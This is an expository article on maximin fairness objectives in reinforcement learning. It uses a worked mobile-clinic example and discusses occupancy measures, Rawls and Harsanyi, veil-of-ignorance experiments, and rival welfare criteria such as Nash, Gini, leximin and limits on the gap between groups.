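# Maximising the reward of the worst-off group in reinforcement learning

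## Rewards that go to groups: the setting and the objective

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns, largely by trial and error, how to act over a series of steps to collect a numerical reward. The usual aim is to maximise the expected total. When the reward stands for something that people receive, such as medical care or disaster relief, the system can achieve a high total while serving some demographic groups well and others hardly at all. The maximin objective is instead to maximise the reward of the group that receives least. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) formulates this objective compactly by counting a single reward separately for each group.

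### Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical model of acting over many steps is the Markov decision process. For example, a mobile clinic might have 11 time steps to spend in three districts, A, B and C. The state is the situation at a given step, which here is the district where the clinic is. An action is a choice open to the operator in that state, which here means staying for the next step or driving to one of the other two districts. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. If the clinic always arrives where the operator sends it, these probabilities are all 0 or 1. If flooding turned the clinic back on one trip in ten, driving from A to B would lead to B with probability 0.9 and back to A with probability 0.1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not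 on how the clinic got there.

The system receives the reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s. A step in A yields 0.1, a step in B 0.2 and a step in C 0.3, whatever the clinic does next. Perhaps C is densely populated, and the staff see more patients there. Travel takes no time, and the operator may start in any district. An episode is one run of H = 11 steps, where H is the horizon.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines a finite-horizon policy as one that assigns a probability to every action in every state at every step. A policy can therefore depend on the step number and choose actions at random. A timetable such as "four steps in A, then four in B, then three in C" is a policy, and so is "draw a district at random before each step". The expected return of a policy is the total reward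 of an episode, averaged over all sources of randomness.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Finding it is usually hard because the system does not know the transition probabilities and has to learn from data. The clinic's operator knows everything about the problem, so the best policy is easy to find. The clinic stays in C for all 11 steps and never visits districts A and B, which gives a return of 11 × 0.3 = 3.3, higher than any other policy.

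The example is artificial, but the same pattern occurs in practice. *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (2021) links the deployment of mobile clinics during the COVID-19 pandemic to poor access and inequity. Some people lived within three miles of a testing clinic, while those in almost 17,000 census tracts had to drive 22 miles on average. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe a digital health programme with too few blood-sugar monitors for its diabetes patients. A planner who maximises the total improvement sends the monitors to the tech-savvy patients, whose blood sugar falls fastest, and a second group that responds more slowly gets none.

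### Occupancy

There is a second way to describe a policy, and it makes returns much easier to handle. The occupancy d(s,a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s during an episode. To compute it, take the probability that the system is in state s and chooses a at step 1, add the same probability for step 2, and so on up to the horizon. (Chen and colleagues keep the steps apart, which matters when rewards change over time. In the clinic they do not.)

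The expected return follows from the occupancy in two moves:

E[ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) ] = Σ_t Σ_{s,a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a) · r(s,a) = Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) · r(s,a)

The first equality holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the expected reward at each step is an average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. The second holds because r(s,a) is the same at every step, so its terms can be gathered and the probabilities that multiply it add up to the occupancy.

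For the clinic, the actions do not affect the reward, so the expected return depends only on the expected number of steps in each district. If d(A), d(B) and d(C) are these numbers, the expected return is 0.1·d(A) + 0.2·d(B) + 0.3·d(C). They sum to 11 but need not be whole numbers. A clinic that picks its district uniformly at random before every step spends an expected 11/3 steps (about 3.67) in each district, and its expected return is 2.2.

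An expected return is thus a linear function of occupancy, so each additional expected visit to a state adds a fixed amount, however many visits there were already. It is generally not linear in the policy's probabilities. If the clinic could reach C only through B, the probability of getting from A to C would be the probability of moving from A to B multiplied by the probability of moving from B to C, and longer episodes involve more of these products.

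A set of numbers is a possible occupancy only if none of them is negative, they match the starting state, and the flow into each state equals the flow out of it. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) recovers a policy from an occupancy by dividing, at each step, the occupancy of a state and action by the total occupancy of that state. The result is the probability that the policy should choose that action in that state. A planner can therefore search over occupancies instead of policies without losing any solutions. For the clinic, it searches over any three non-negative numbers that add up to 11.

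### Group returns and the maximin objective

To bring people into the model, Eaton and colleagues attach features to each state, for instance the demographics of the population it represents, and use them to mark the groups to which the state belongs. The group membership function g(s) equals 1 if state s belongs to group g and 0 otherwise. The group return is the expected reward that the policy earns in that group's states:

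V^g(π) = E[ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) · g(s_t) ] = Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) · r(s,a) · g(s)

Here π is the policy. The formula differs from the ordinary expected return only by the factor g(s), which sets the reward earned outside the group's states to zero. Group returns are therefore also linear in occupancy.

In the three-district example the groups are simply the residents of A, of B and of C. Three policies compare as follows.

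| Policy | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Total | Lowest group return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in C | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 4 steps in A, 4 in B, 3 in C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Random district at every step | 0.37 | 0.73 | 1.10 | 2.2 | 0.37 |

A state may also belong to several groups, and each group then receives the full reward. If A and B were both rural, a fourth group, rural residents, would have a return of 1.2 under the second policy, and the group returns would add up to more than the total.

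The maximin objective is to choose the policy whose lowest group return is as high as possible:

max_π min_g V^g(π)

The inner part of the formula gives the lowest group return under a policy, and the outer part selects the policy for which that return is greatest. By this standard the 4-4-3 timetable beats the random policy, 0.4 to 0.37, although its total return is smaller. Both beat staying in C, but the clinic can do better than either.

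Many papers, including that of Eaton and colleagues, call the same objective "minimax". The name fits problems about losses, where the aim is to minimise the loss of the worst-off group, which is the largest. The two problems are the same if a loss is treated as a negative reward. Killian and colleagues use both words for one objective, with "minimax reward" in their abstract and "maximin reward" in the body of the paper. Eaton and colleagues also use "minimax" for a related problem, in which the policy maximises total reward while keeping every group's return at or above a guaranteed minimum α. When α is the highest minimum that any policy can achieve, the solution to that problem is also a maximin policy.

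The objective takes the expectation first and then the minimum, so it depends on how each group fares on average. Zhang and Shah (2015), in *On Fairness in Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, distinguish this from the expected minimum, which takes the lowest group return in each episode and averages it over episodes. Suppose the operator draws one district at random and parks there for the whole episode. Each group's expected return is the same as in the last row of the table, so the lowest is still 0.37. But in every episode two districts get nothing, so the expected minimum is 0. The expected minimum can never exceed the minimum of the expectations. Zhang and Shah suggest the maximin objective for cases like cloud computing, where customers care about their own average service over a period, and the expected minimum for cases like an assembly line, where the slowest station limits the line's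 output.

Standard algorithms cannot optimise the maximin objective directly, because they maximise the expected return of a single reward, and the lowest group return cannot be written that way. In the clinic example, such a reward would have to give each district a value that makes the expected return equal the lowest group return for every timetable. Staying in A leaves B and C with nothing, so a step in A would have to be worth 0, and so would a step in B or C. Every timetable would then score 0, but the 4-4-3 timetable has a lowest group return of 0.4.

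The minimum is also only one way to combine several returns into a single number. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) replaces the total with a class of fairness functions. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) surveys the field's definitions of fairness and finds them highly inconsistent, some of them mutually exclusive.

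### Where the objective came from

Concern for the worst-off party came to reinforcement learning from John Rawls's theory of justice and from communication networks, where engineers allocate capacity to help the worst-served user. In 2014, Zhang and Shah's *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* applied it to sequential decisions. In their model, one central policy acts for several agents, each with its own reward function. The policy maximises the lowest expected return among the agents, plus a very small multiple of their average return. The average term breaks ties. Without it, a maximin policy might pass up a gain for a better-off agent that would leave no one worse off.

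Zhang and Shah tested the criterion on a factory problem in which four agents shared 20 units of resources. The policy that maximised the total gave the agents returns of about 117, 184, 291 and 444. Under the fairness criterion, each agent got about 251. The worst-off agent's return more than doubled, while the total fell by only 3 per cent. The fall can be larger in other problems. For example, the clinic's total falls by over a third when it moves from staying in C to the 4-4-3 timetable.

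A parallel line of work comes from classification, where a model makes one prediction about each person, with no sequence of steps. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) measures a classifier's average loss in each group. Among the classifiers that cannot be improved for one group without harming another, it chooses the one whose largest group loss is smallest. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) credits that paper with the proposal and adds algorithms that provably converge if ordinary training without fairness goals can be solved. It also lets groups overlap and studies a relaxed version that minimises overall error while holding every group's error below a chosen limit. The guaranteed minimum α is the counterpart of that limit for rewards.

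Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who co-wrote that paper, were among the six people who brought the group version to reinforcement learning in 2025. This changes the problem because a policy decides which states the system visits, so it can leave a group out altogether, as the clinic does with A and B. A classifier gives every person in the data a prediction, good or bad, and cannot change how many people from each group appear there.

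Eaton and colleagues' formulation is narrower than Zhang and Shah's. Zhang and Shah gave each agent a separate reward function, whereas Eaton and colleagues define each objective as "a state-based reweighting of a single scalar reward function". This is the special case of Zhang and Shah's model in which party i's reward is r(s,a)·g_i(s), where g_i marks the states of group i. Adding a group requires only a 0 or a 1 for every state, not a new reward function, which makes it practical to consider very large collections of overlapping groups, such as all combinations of race, gender and income. The formulation loses some detail, because all the groups present in a state receive the same reward there. If a treatment helps one of them and does nothing for another, both are credited equally unless the designer splits the state in two.

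## Deciding whether the worst-off group is the right target

The maximin objective ranks policies by the reward of the worst-off group, but a designer still has to decide whether that is the right way to rank them. The best-known argument for judging an arrangement by how its worst-off members fare comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. His principle applies to much less than the shared name "maximin" suggests, and its critics still thought it went too far.

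### Rawls's difference principle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, class or talents. He argued that they would agree on two principles. The first secures equal basic liberties for everyone, such as the vote, freedom of speech and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if the positions that carry them are open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. This last condition is called the difference principle.

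The difference principle applies only after a society has satisfied the principles of liberty and fair opportunity, in that order. A government could not, for example, justify restricting the vote by arguing that the poorest would earn more as a result.

The principle applies to the basic structure of society, meaning its main political, economic and social institutions. It measures advantage in primary goods, which are things a rational person wants whatever else they want, such as income, wealth and opportunities. It compares representative positions rather than named individuals, so what matters is how much a typical person in the lowest position can expect under each set of institutions.

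Decision theory already used "maximin" for the rule of choosing, under uncertainty, the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The economist John Harsanyi gave an example of the rule's consequences in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). Someone in New York can take a dull job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but the Chicago job requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, the rule requires taking the dull job, however small the risk and however good the alternative.

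Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called this rule and his criterion of fair distribution "two very different things" and tried to defend the criterion without relying on the rule. The objective in reinforcement learning is also a criterion of distribution, since it takes the minimum over groups but averages over chance. If the mobile clinic broke down in one episode out of 10,000, each group's return would fall by at most one part in 10,000. Under the rule for uncertainty, a timetable's value would depend only on what happened in the episode with the breakdown.

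### What the learning objective keeps and drops

The maximin objective keeps the core of the difference principle. It ranks arrangements by the prospects of the worst-off position and allows inequality that does not make that position worse off. It also compares groups by their expected reward, much as Rawls compares what representative people can expect.

The reward in a learning problem usually measures one benefit of one service, while Rawls's primary goods cover a person's general means of living. Suppose district A already has two hospitals and district C has none. Residents of A still count as the worst off whenever the clinic earns the least reward there, because the group return includes only what the policy delivers. A designer could add each district's existing care to its return, but the objective doesn't require this.

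Rawls identifies the least advantaged as those with the fewest primary goods, whereas the designer of a learning problem usually fixes the groups beforehand by race, gender, income or place. A group's return is also a sum, so the group's size can affect it. The formula also leaves out the principles that Rawls ranks first. If treating patients without their consent raised the lowest group return, a maximin policy would do so unless the designer ruled it out separately.

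It is doubtful whether the difference principle applies to such policies. In a 1974 passage quoted by Harsanyi, Rawls wrote that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle" and denied that it was for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor treats patients or a university treats its students. A clinic's timetable looks micro, while a system that allocates a country's hospital beds or home loans might be macro. But private companies run many such systems, and philosophers disagree about whether companies belong to the basic structure. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some scholars include only institutions with the legal power to coerce, while others include any institution whose effects are profound enough. On the first view, the principle doesn't cover a private bank's lending policy, however many people it affects. Citing Rawls is therefore not enough to justify the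 maximin objective, which needs its own defence in each application.

### Harsanyi's objection

As a utilitarian, Harsanyi held that the right arrangement does the most good overall, counting everyone's interests equally. His main objection to the difference principle concerns people who are hard to help. In his example, two patients have pneumonia, but there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the second patient gets the drug because they are less fortunate. Harsanyi thought that common sense and utilitarian ethics both favour treating the first.

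The maximin objective leads to nearly the same result for a different reason. Suppose the reward is months of life gained, and the drug would give the first patient 480 months and the second 4. A policy may choose at random, so let p be the first patient's chance of getting the drug. The lower of the two expected gains is highest when they are equal, at 480p = 4(1 − p), which gives p = 1/121. The second patient then gets the drug more than 99 times in 100, and each patient can expect about 4 extra months. The policy favours the second patient because they gain so little from treatment, not because they were worse off to begin with.

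Harsanyi added a case in which a society must spend a surplus either on teaching a gifted mathematician or on training that would bring a severely disabled person a trivial improvement. He was most disturbed by the absolute priority given to the worst-off person, whose slightest interest overrides the greatest interests of everyone else, however many they are.

Rawls knew of such implications and defended them with Kant's principle that people are ends in themselves, not merely means. On this view, passing over one person because another would benefit more treats the first as a means. Harsanyi found this argument forced, because using someone as a means is using that person's body or abilities for others' benefit, and a patient who goes without a drug has not been used like this. Even if passing someone over did treat them as a means, the argument would count more strongly against the difference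 principle, which can sacrifice one person's vital need to someone else's minor one.

Harsanyi wrote this critique in 1973, and Rawls made his remark about macro and micro principles in reply. Harsanyi answered in a postscript that his examples did not depend on scale. A health service must decide whether scarce staff should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He also asked how many people it would take for one moral principle to replace another.

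This answer is strong against the claim that scale alone matters, but weaker against the idea that basic institutions are special because they shape people's whole lives. That idea doesn't help defend maximin for a diabetes programme with too few monitors, where deciding who gets one is very close to the doctor's choice between patients. Anyone who wants to apply maximin to such a policy has to answer Harsanyi's objection directly.

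Harsanyi rejected maximin for some purposes, but he thought it would agree with utilitarianism in most situations. He accepted it as an approximation in studies of taxation, where it has the advantage of needing few detailed comparisons of how much different people gain. He thought a person behind the veil of ignorance should treat every position as equally likely and maximise expected benefit. Philosophers still dispute such assumptions. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's version, the people behind the veil must know how many of them would end up in each social class, and *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* questions whether anyone could know this for some of the principles on offer. This is less of a problem for a designer who has census figures for each district.

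### What people choose behind the veil

Rawls and Harsanyi made different predictions about what people would choose if they did not know their own position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, where participants chose principles for an AI assistant. The five online studies had 2,508 participants, or 2,101 after excluding those who failed a comprehension test.

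Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, with one field per member. The other three players were in fact computer programs. Some fields had many trees and others few, and participants were promised a larger bonus for a larger harvest. An AI assistant would add to the harvest, and the participant chose which of two principles it would follow. Under the first, it would help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Under the second, it would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields. In the control condition, participants knew their field before choosing. The other participants chose behind the veil and learned their field afterwards.

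In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as in the control condition, though with 239 recruits the estimate was imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). The second and third studies had about 890 recruits each and gave odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. In the third, participants steered a figure through a game in real time. In the fourth, the researchers told participants that the other players were programs, and the odds ratio was 4.5. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only bar charts of the results, and the effect was no longer statistically significant.

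After the round, the researchers also gave participants a new random field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and would now lose by it, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent in the control condition. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest and would now lose by it, the figures were 29 and 33 per cent respectively.

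Weidinger and colleagues conclude that concern for fairness drove these choices more than fear of ending up with a bad field. In the first study, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. This probably overstates the difference, because participants explained themselves after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call the choice fair.

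The studies are good evidence that people favour the worst-off more when they do not know their own position, but weaker evidence for the maximin objective. The participants lived in the United Kingdom, played for at most £1.50 in harvest bonuses and had only two options. Weidinger and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people preferred a hybrid, with a minimum for everyone and as large a total as possible above it. That is much closer to maximising total reward under a guaranteed minimum α. *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, a survey of this field by Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), also reports that people choose differently behind a veil than they do as a social planner, which is the position of someone designing a policy, and that policies giving priority to the worse-off will not necessarily have majority support.

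### Rival targets on one example

A small change to the clinic example shows how much the choice of target matters. Suppose the site in A closes after the fourth step, so A's return cannot exceed 0.4. The operator may also leave the clinic at a depot, where it treats no one. There are still 11 steps, and the rewards per step are still 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) compares the minimum with two other ways of combining returns. Nash welfare is the product of the returns. Generalised Gini welfare is a weighted sum in which lower returns get larger weights and the weights add up to 1. It equals the minimum when the lowest return gets all the weight.

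Leximin extends the maximin objective by breaking ties. It compares two policies by their lowest group return, then by their second-lowest if the lowest are equal, and so on. Rawls adopted this as the more general form of his principle. A designer can also maximise total reward while limiting the gap between groups' returns. Setting that limit to zero requires equal returns.

| Target | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Total | Steps at depot |
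|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Gini welfare, weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 0 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 2.64 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 0.37 | 0.73 | 1.10 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Maximin, ties broken by total reward | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Leximin | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Total reward, gap at most 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.17 |
| Highest equal returns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.67 |

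Gini welfare can leave the worst-off district with nothing, even though that district has the largest weight. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, a step in A, the worst-off district, raises the weighted sum by 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. A step split between B and C to keep their returns equal raises each return by 0.12 and the weighted sum by 0.12 × (1/3 + 1/6) = 0.06. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 make the Gini policy the same as the leximin policy. Gini welfare is therefore a family of targets, and the choice of weights matters as much as the choice of formula.

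Maximising Nash welfare divides the time equally. If the clinic spends a, b and c steps in the three districts, the product of the returns is 0.1a × 0.2b × 0.3c = 0.006abc, which for a fixed total number of steps is largest when a, b and c are equal. The rates affect only the constant 0.006, so they don't change how the time is divided.

The leximin policy first maximises the lowest return, which gives A its 4 steps and a return of 0.4. With A's return fixed, it then maximises the lower of the other two returns. Of the remaining 7 steps, B gets 4.2 and C gets 2.8, for a return of 0.84 each.

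The last four policies in the table all have a lowest return of 0.4, the highest possible. The plain maximin objective therefore ranks them equally, even though one keeps the clinic at the depot for a third of the episode.

### Equal returns and limits on the gap

A common argument for the maximin objective is that it is better for everyone than equality. Eaton and colleagues write that every group has a higher reward in a maximin solution than in any solution with equal rewards. A slightly weaker statement is true, and the proof is short. Let v* be the lowest group return under a maximin policy π*, and let π be any policy that gives every group the same return c. The lowest group return under π is c, and no policy has a lowest return above v*, so c ≤ v*. For every group g, then,

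V^g(π*) ≥ v* ≥ c = V^g(π).

No group does worse under a maximin policy than under the equal-return policy, but some groups may do no better. In the table, A gets 0.4 under both leximin and equal returns. That equal-return policy is itself a maximin policy, so a solver without a tie-breaking rule could return it. All groups are strictly better off exactly when c is below v*. The argument for maximin over equality is still good, as long as the designer also deals with ties.

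Equal returns may not be possible. In the clinic example they are, because the depot lets the clinic treat no one. Without the depot, the clinic would have to spend all 11 steps in the districts and could not keep B's and C's returns as low as A's 0.4. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, study single decisions with two groups and two actions and find that a policy with equal outcomes may not exist. One does exist if the better action gives the less responsive group at least as much as the worse action gives the more responsive group. They also distinguish equal outcomes from equal actions. The clinic's Nash policy has equal actions because it spends the same time in each district, but C gets three times as much as A.

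In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023) seek a policy that maximises the decision maker's reward while the returns of any two groups differ by at most a chosen ε. The decision maker's reward need not be the same as the groups' reward. For example, a bank may want repayments, while applicants want loans. The groups are separate populations that may respond differently to the same action.

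One of their examples is a grid of four rooms in which two groups start at about the same distance from a goal. Members of one group always move as intended, while the other group's moves are partly random. The limit makes the first group take longer routes, so that both groups take about the same time, but nobody in the slower group arrives any sooner. The limit has the same effect in the table, where the clinic spends 1.17 steps at the depot because further treatment in B or C would make the gap too wide.

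Satija and colleagues warn against using their algorithms where holding back the better-off group would be inappropriate, and they suggest changing the environment to help the other group instead. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) uses a separate reward signal to narrow the gap, and its method respects a "no-harm" principle under suitable settings. A limit on the gap makes sense where the difference itself does harm, for example where a lower admission rate discourages a group from applying. In medical care or disaster relief, leaving a clinic idle to narrow the gap does not seem to help anyone.

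### Two axioms that the minimum fails

Mandal and Gan propose four axioms, conditions that any reasonable measure of fairness should meet, for choosing a target when every agent has its own reward function. The minimum satisfies two of them and fails the other two. The two it satisfies are anonymity, which requires that relabelling the agents make no difference, and continuity, which requires that any policy ranked between a better and a worse one can be matched by blending the occupancies of those two.

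Pareto optimality requires that a policy score strictly higher than another if it gives no agent less and at least one agent more. Scoring policies by the worst-off agent's reward can violate this, as an example with one state and two actions shows. Agent 1 gets a reward of 1 from either action, while agent 2 gets 1 from action a and 2 from action b. Over H steps, always choosing a gives the agents H and H, and always choosing b gives them H and 2H. The second policy is better for agent 2 and no worse for agent 1, but both policies score H.

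This failure is easy to repair. One way is to use leximin. If one policy gives no group less than another policy does and gives some group more, its returns, sorted from lowest to highest, are at least as high at every position and higher at one or more, so leximin ranks it higher. Another way is to choose the maximin policy with the largest sum of group returns. Any policy that improved on it for one group without harming another would also be a maximin policy and would have a larger sum, so no such policy exists. Zhang and Shah's small bonus for the average return works in a similar way.

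Breaking ties by total reward serves the same purpose when every state belongs to exactly one group, but it can select a worse policy when groups overlap. Suppose the groups are women, rural residents and a third group whose return is so low that it is always the worst off, and no policy can change that return. All policies then tie. A step in one village yields 0.9 and counts for both women and rural residents. A step in a second place yields 1 and counts only for women, and a step in a third place yields 1 and counts only for rural residents. Two steps in the village give each of these two groups 1.8, for a total reward of 1.8. One step in each of the other places gives each group only 1, but the total reward is 2, so the tie-break selects the policy that is worse for both groups.

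The second axiom that the minimum fails is independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality. It requires two policies to rank the same way in two different problems if, for every agent, the ratio of its return under one policy to its return under the other is the same in both problems. Mandal and Gan's counterexample again has one state and two actions. Agent 1 gets 1 from a and 0 from b in both problems. Agent 2 gets 1/4 from a and 3/4 from b in the first problem, and four times as much, 1 and 3, in the second. (Rewards above 1 fall outside the paper's own model, but dividing every reward by 3 would fix this without changing the rankings.) The average returns per step are as follows.

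| Policy | Agent 1 | Agent 2, first problem | Agent 2, second problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a with probability 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Choose a with probability 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| Ratio of the two | 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

The ratios are the same in both problems. In the first problem, the minimum is 0.5 under the first policy and 0.375 under the second, so the first policy is better. In the second problem, the minimums are 0.5 and 0.75, so the second policy is better.

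How serious this failure is depends on where the rewards come from. The axiom implies that multiplying one agent's rewards by a constant should make no difference. That is sensible if each agent reports its satisfaction on its own scale, because a factor of four may then mean nothing. But in the formulation of Eaton and colleagues, every group return counts the same scalar reward, so a group whose return is four times as high has received four times as much, and a concern for the worst-off has to take this into account. Leximin compares the same levels and also fails the axiom, as the example shows, but that is not much of an objection in this formulation.

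Mandal and Gan prove that Nash welfare is the only measure that meets all four axioms, apart from measures that always rank policies as it does, provided that at least four actions are available in each state. Gini welfare fails independence. They also show that the Nash policy gives each agent at least 1/n of what it would get under a maximin policy, where n is the number of agents. The proof uses the fact that the logarithm of the product is a concave function of occupancy. At its highest point, no shift towards another policy can increase it, and this condition works out as

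Σ_i V_i(π) / V_i(π_Nash) ≤ n for every policy π.

None of the terms is negative, so each is at most n. Since π can be any policy, the Nash policy guarantees each agent at least 1/n of the most that any policy could give it. This is a real protection with three groups but may be very little with 64. Mandal and Gan construct cases in which an agent gets barely more than 1/n of its maximin return.

Nash welfare is also harder to learn. Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy over all training episodes. Mandal and Gan prove that regret for Nash welfare grows exponentially with the number of agents in the worst case, while their regret bound for the minimum does not depend on that number. Part of the difference is due to scale, since the product of n agents' returns can be as large as H^n.

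### A group that can hardly be helped

Harsanyi's main objection still applies with leximin or a tie-break. Suppose that the site in A stays open throughout, but a step there yields only 0.01. The maximin policy makes the three returns equal, so the time in each district is inversely proportional to its reward per step. The clinic spends 10.2 of its 11 steps in A, and each district gets about 0.10. The Nash policy spends equal time in each district, which gives A 0.04, B 0.73 and C 1.10. Under the maximin policy, A gets less than 0.07 more than under the Nash policy, while B gets 0.63 less and C gets 1.00 less.

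If a step in A yields 0.001, the clinic spends 10.9 steps there, which is nearly all its time, and every district gets about 0.011. If a step in A yields exactly 0, the lowest return is 0 whatever the clinic does, so leximin ranks policies by the returns of the other two districts. The clinic then spends no time in A, and the other two districts get 1.32 each. A policy that depends so heavily on a difference the designer probably couldn't measure is difficult to defend.

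The objectives differ most in how much time such a group can take up. Maximising total reward gives it no time, and Nash welfare gives A a third of the time as long as A's rate is above zero. Under the maximin objective, the time is limited only by constraints in the problem, such as the closing time that held A to 4 steps.

A guaranteed minimum lets the designer set the limit directly. The floor α can be lower than the highest one possible, and Eaton and colleagues note that each group can have its own. With a rate of 0.01 in A, the designer might require a return of 0.03 there and 0.5 in B and C. The clinic would then spend 3 steps in A, 2.5 in B and 5.5 in C, for returns of 0.03, 0.5 and 1.65. Someone has to choose and defend these numbers, whereas the plain maximin objective doesn't require them. A low floor can also make an old disadvantage permanent. If the clinic achieves little in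 A because the district has no pharmacy or passable roads, a designer who sets a low floor there treats this neglect as unchangeable, when it may be better to build the road.

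## Marking which groups each state belongs to and counting their reward

After choosing the maximin objective, a designer has to specify g(s), the groups each state belongs to, and decide how to add up each group's reward. These decisions can matter as much as the choice of objective. For example, if one unit of reward is shared among a hundred people, the same ten people can receive a tenth, a quarter or all of it, depending only on how the designer marks the states and counts the reward.

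### What a state stands for

In the clinic example, a state represents a place. Eaton and colleagues consider similar cases, such as neighbourhoods awaiting disaster relief, but they also let a state represent one person.

Real districts are hard to mark because their residents belong to different groups. Suppose 60 per cent of A's residents have low incomes and 40 per cent do not. Marking A with both groups credits each with all the reward earned there, while marking it only with the majority gives the minority none. Fractional marks of 0.6 and 0.4 would be more accurate, since a step that yields 0.1 would then give the two groups 0.06 and 0.04. Group returns would still be linear in occupancy because each mark is a fixed number. However, many of Eaton and colleagues' results require marks of 0 or 1. A designer who relies on those results can instead split the district into smaller areas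 with more uniform populations.

A state can also describe the person now being served. In *Fairness with Dynamics*, Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) model a bank that repeatedly decides whether to lend to an applicant. The state combines the applicant's subpopulation with a credit record of two numbers, one that rises with each repayment and one that rises with each default. A refusal may also raise the default number, because an applicant who is turned away may have to borrow on worse terms and become less able to repay. Every state describes one person, so the group marks are exact.

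*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does not mark states by group. The groups share the same states, actions and rewards, but each has its own starting states and transition probabilities. A designer can convert this into the marked form by making the group part of the state. Each episode then starts in a randomly chosen group and follows that group's transition probabilities. If a share p_g of episodes begins with group g, the group return V^g in the combined problem is p_g times the return the group would have in its own problem. Small groups therefore have small returns even when the policy serves their members well.

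Marking states by group does not work when a state describes the whole population at once. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, use a simulation in which a state lists whether each person in a social network is susceptible, infected or recovered. The planner vaccinates at most one person per step. Every state includes members of both groups, so marking it 0 or 1 cannot separate them. Xu and colleagues instead give each group its own number at every step, such as the number of vaccinations its members receive. This number depends on the action as well as the state, so each group again has its own reward function, as in Zhang and Shah's model.

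### Whose reward it is

Like Satija and colleagues, Wen and colleagues give the decision maker its own reward. The bank's reward is its expected profit minus a penalty for risk, while the applicant's reward is 1 for a loan offer and 0 for a refusal. Eaton and colleagues' formulation has only one scalar reward, so that reward has to measure what people receive. If a designer used the bank's profit as the reward and counted it by group, the lowest group return would be the profit from the least profitable group, and the maximin objective would reward earning more from those customers.

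A reward can be counted for the right group and still measure the wrong thing. For example, giving every loan offer a reward of 1 treats a loan that the applicant will repay the same as one that will end in default and damage their credit record.

It also matters whether a group's members split the reward or each receive all of it. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE* built a simulation of 100 people in five overlapping groups. At each step, a planner distributes one unit of reward among the groups by choosing one of seven random options. Every member of a group receives the full amount that the group gets, so a unit for the largest group, which has 74 members, adds 74 to the sum of individual rewards, while a unit for a group with 46 members adds 46. Street lighting works roughly like this, but a clinic appointment that one patient uses is no longer available to another.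 In the simulation, a group's reward is already an amount per person, so it should not be divided by the group's size. The reward from a clinic's appointments does have to be divided by the number of residents.

### When people move between groups

Some group memberships are permanent, but those based on income, health or address can change, and a policy may cause the change. The group return uses the state at the time of each reward, so when someone moves to a state marked for a different group, their later rewards count for that group.

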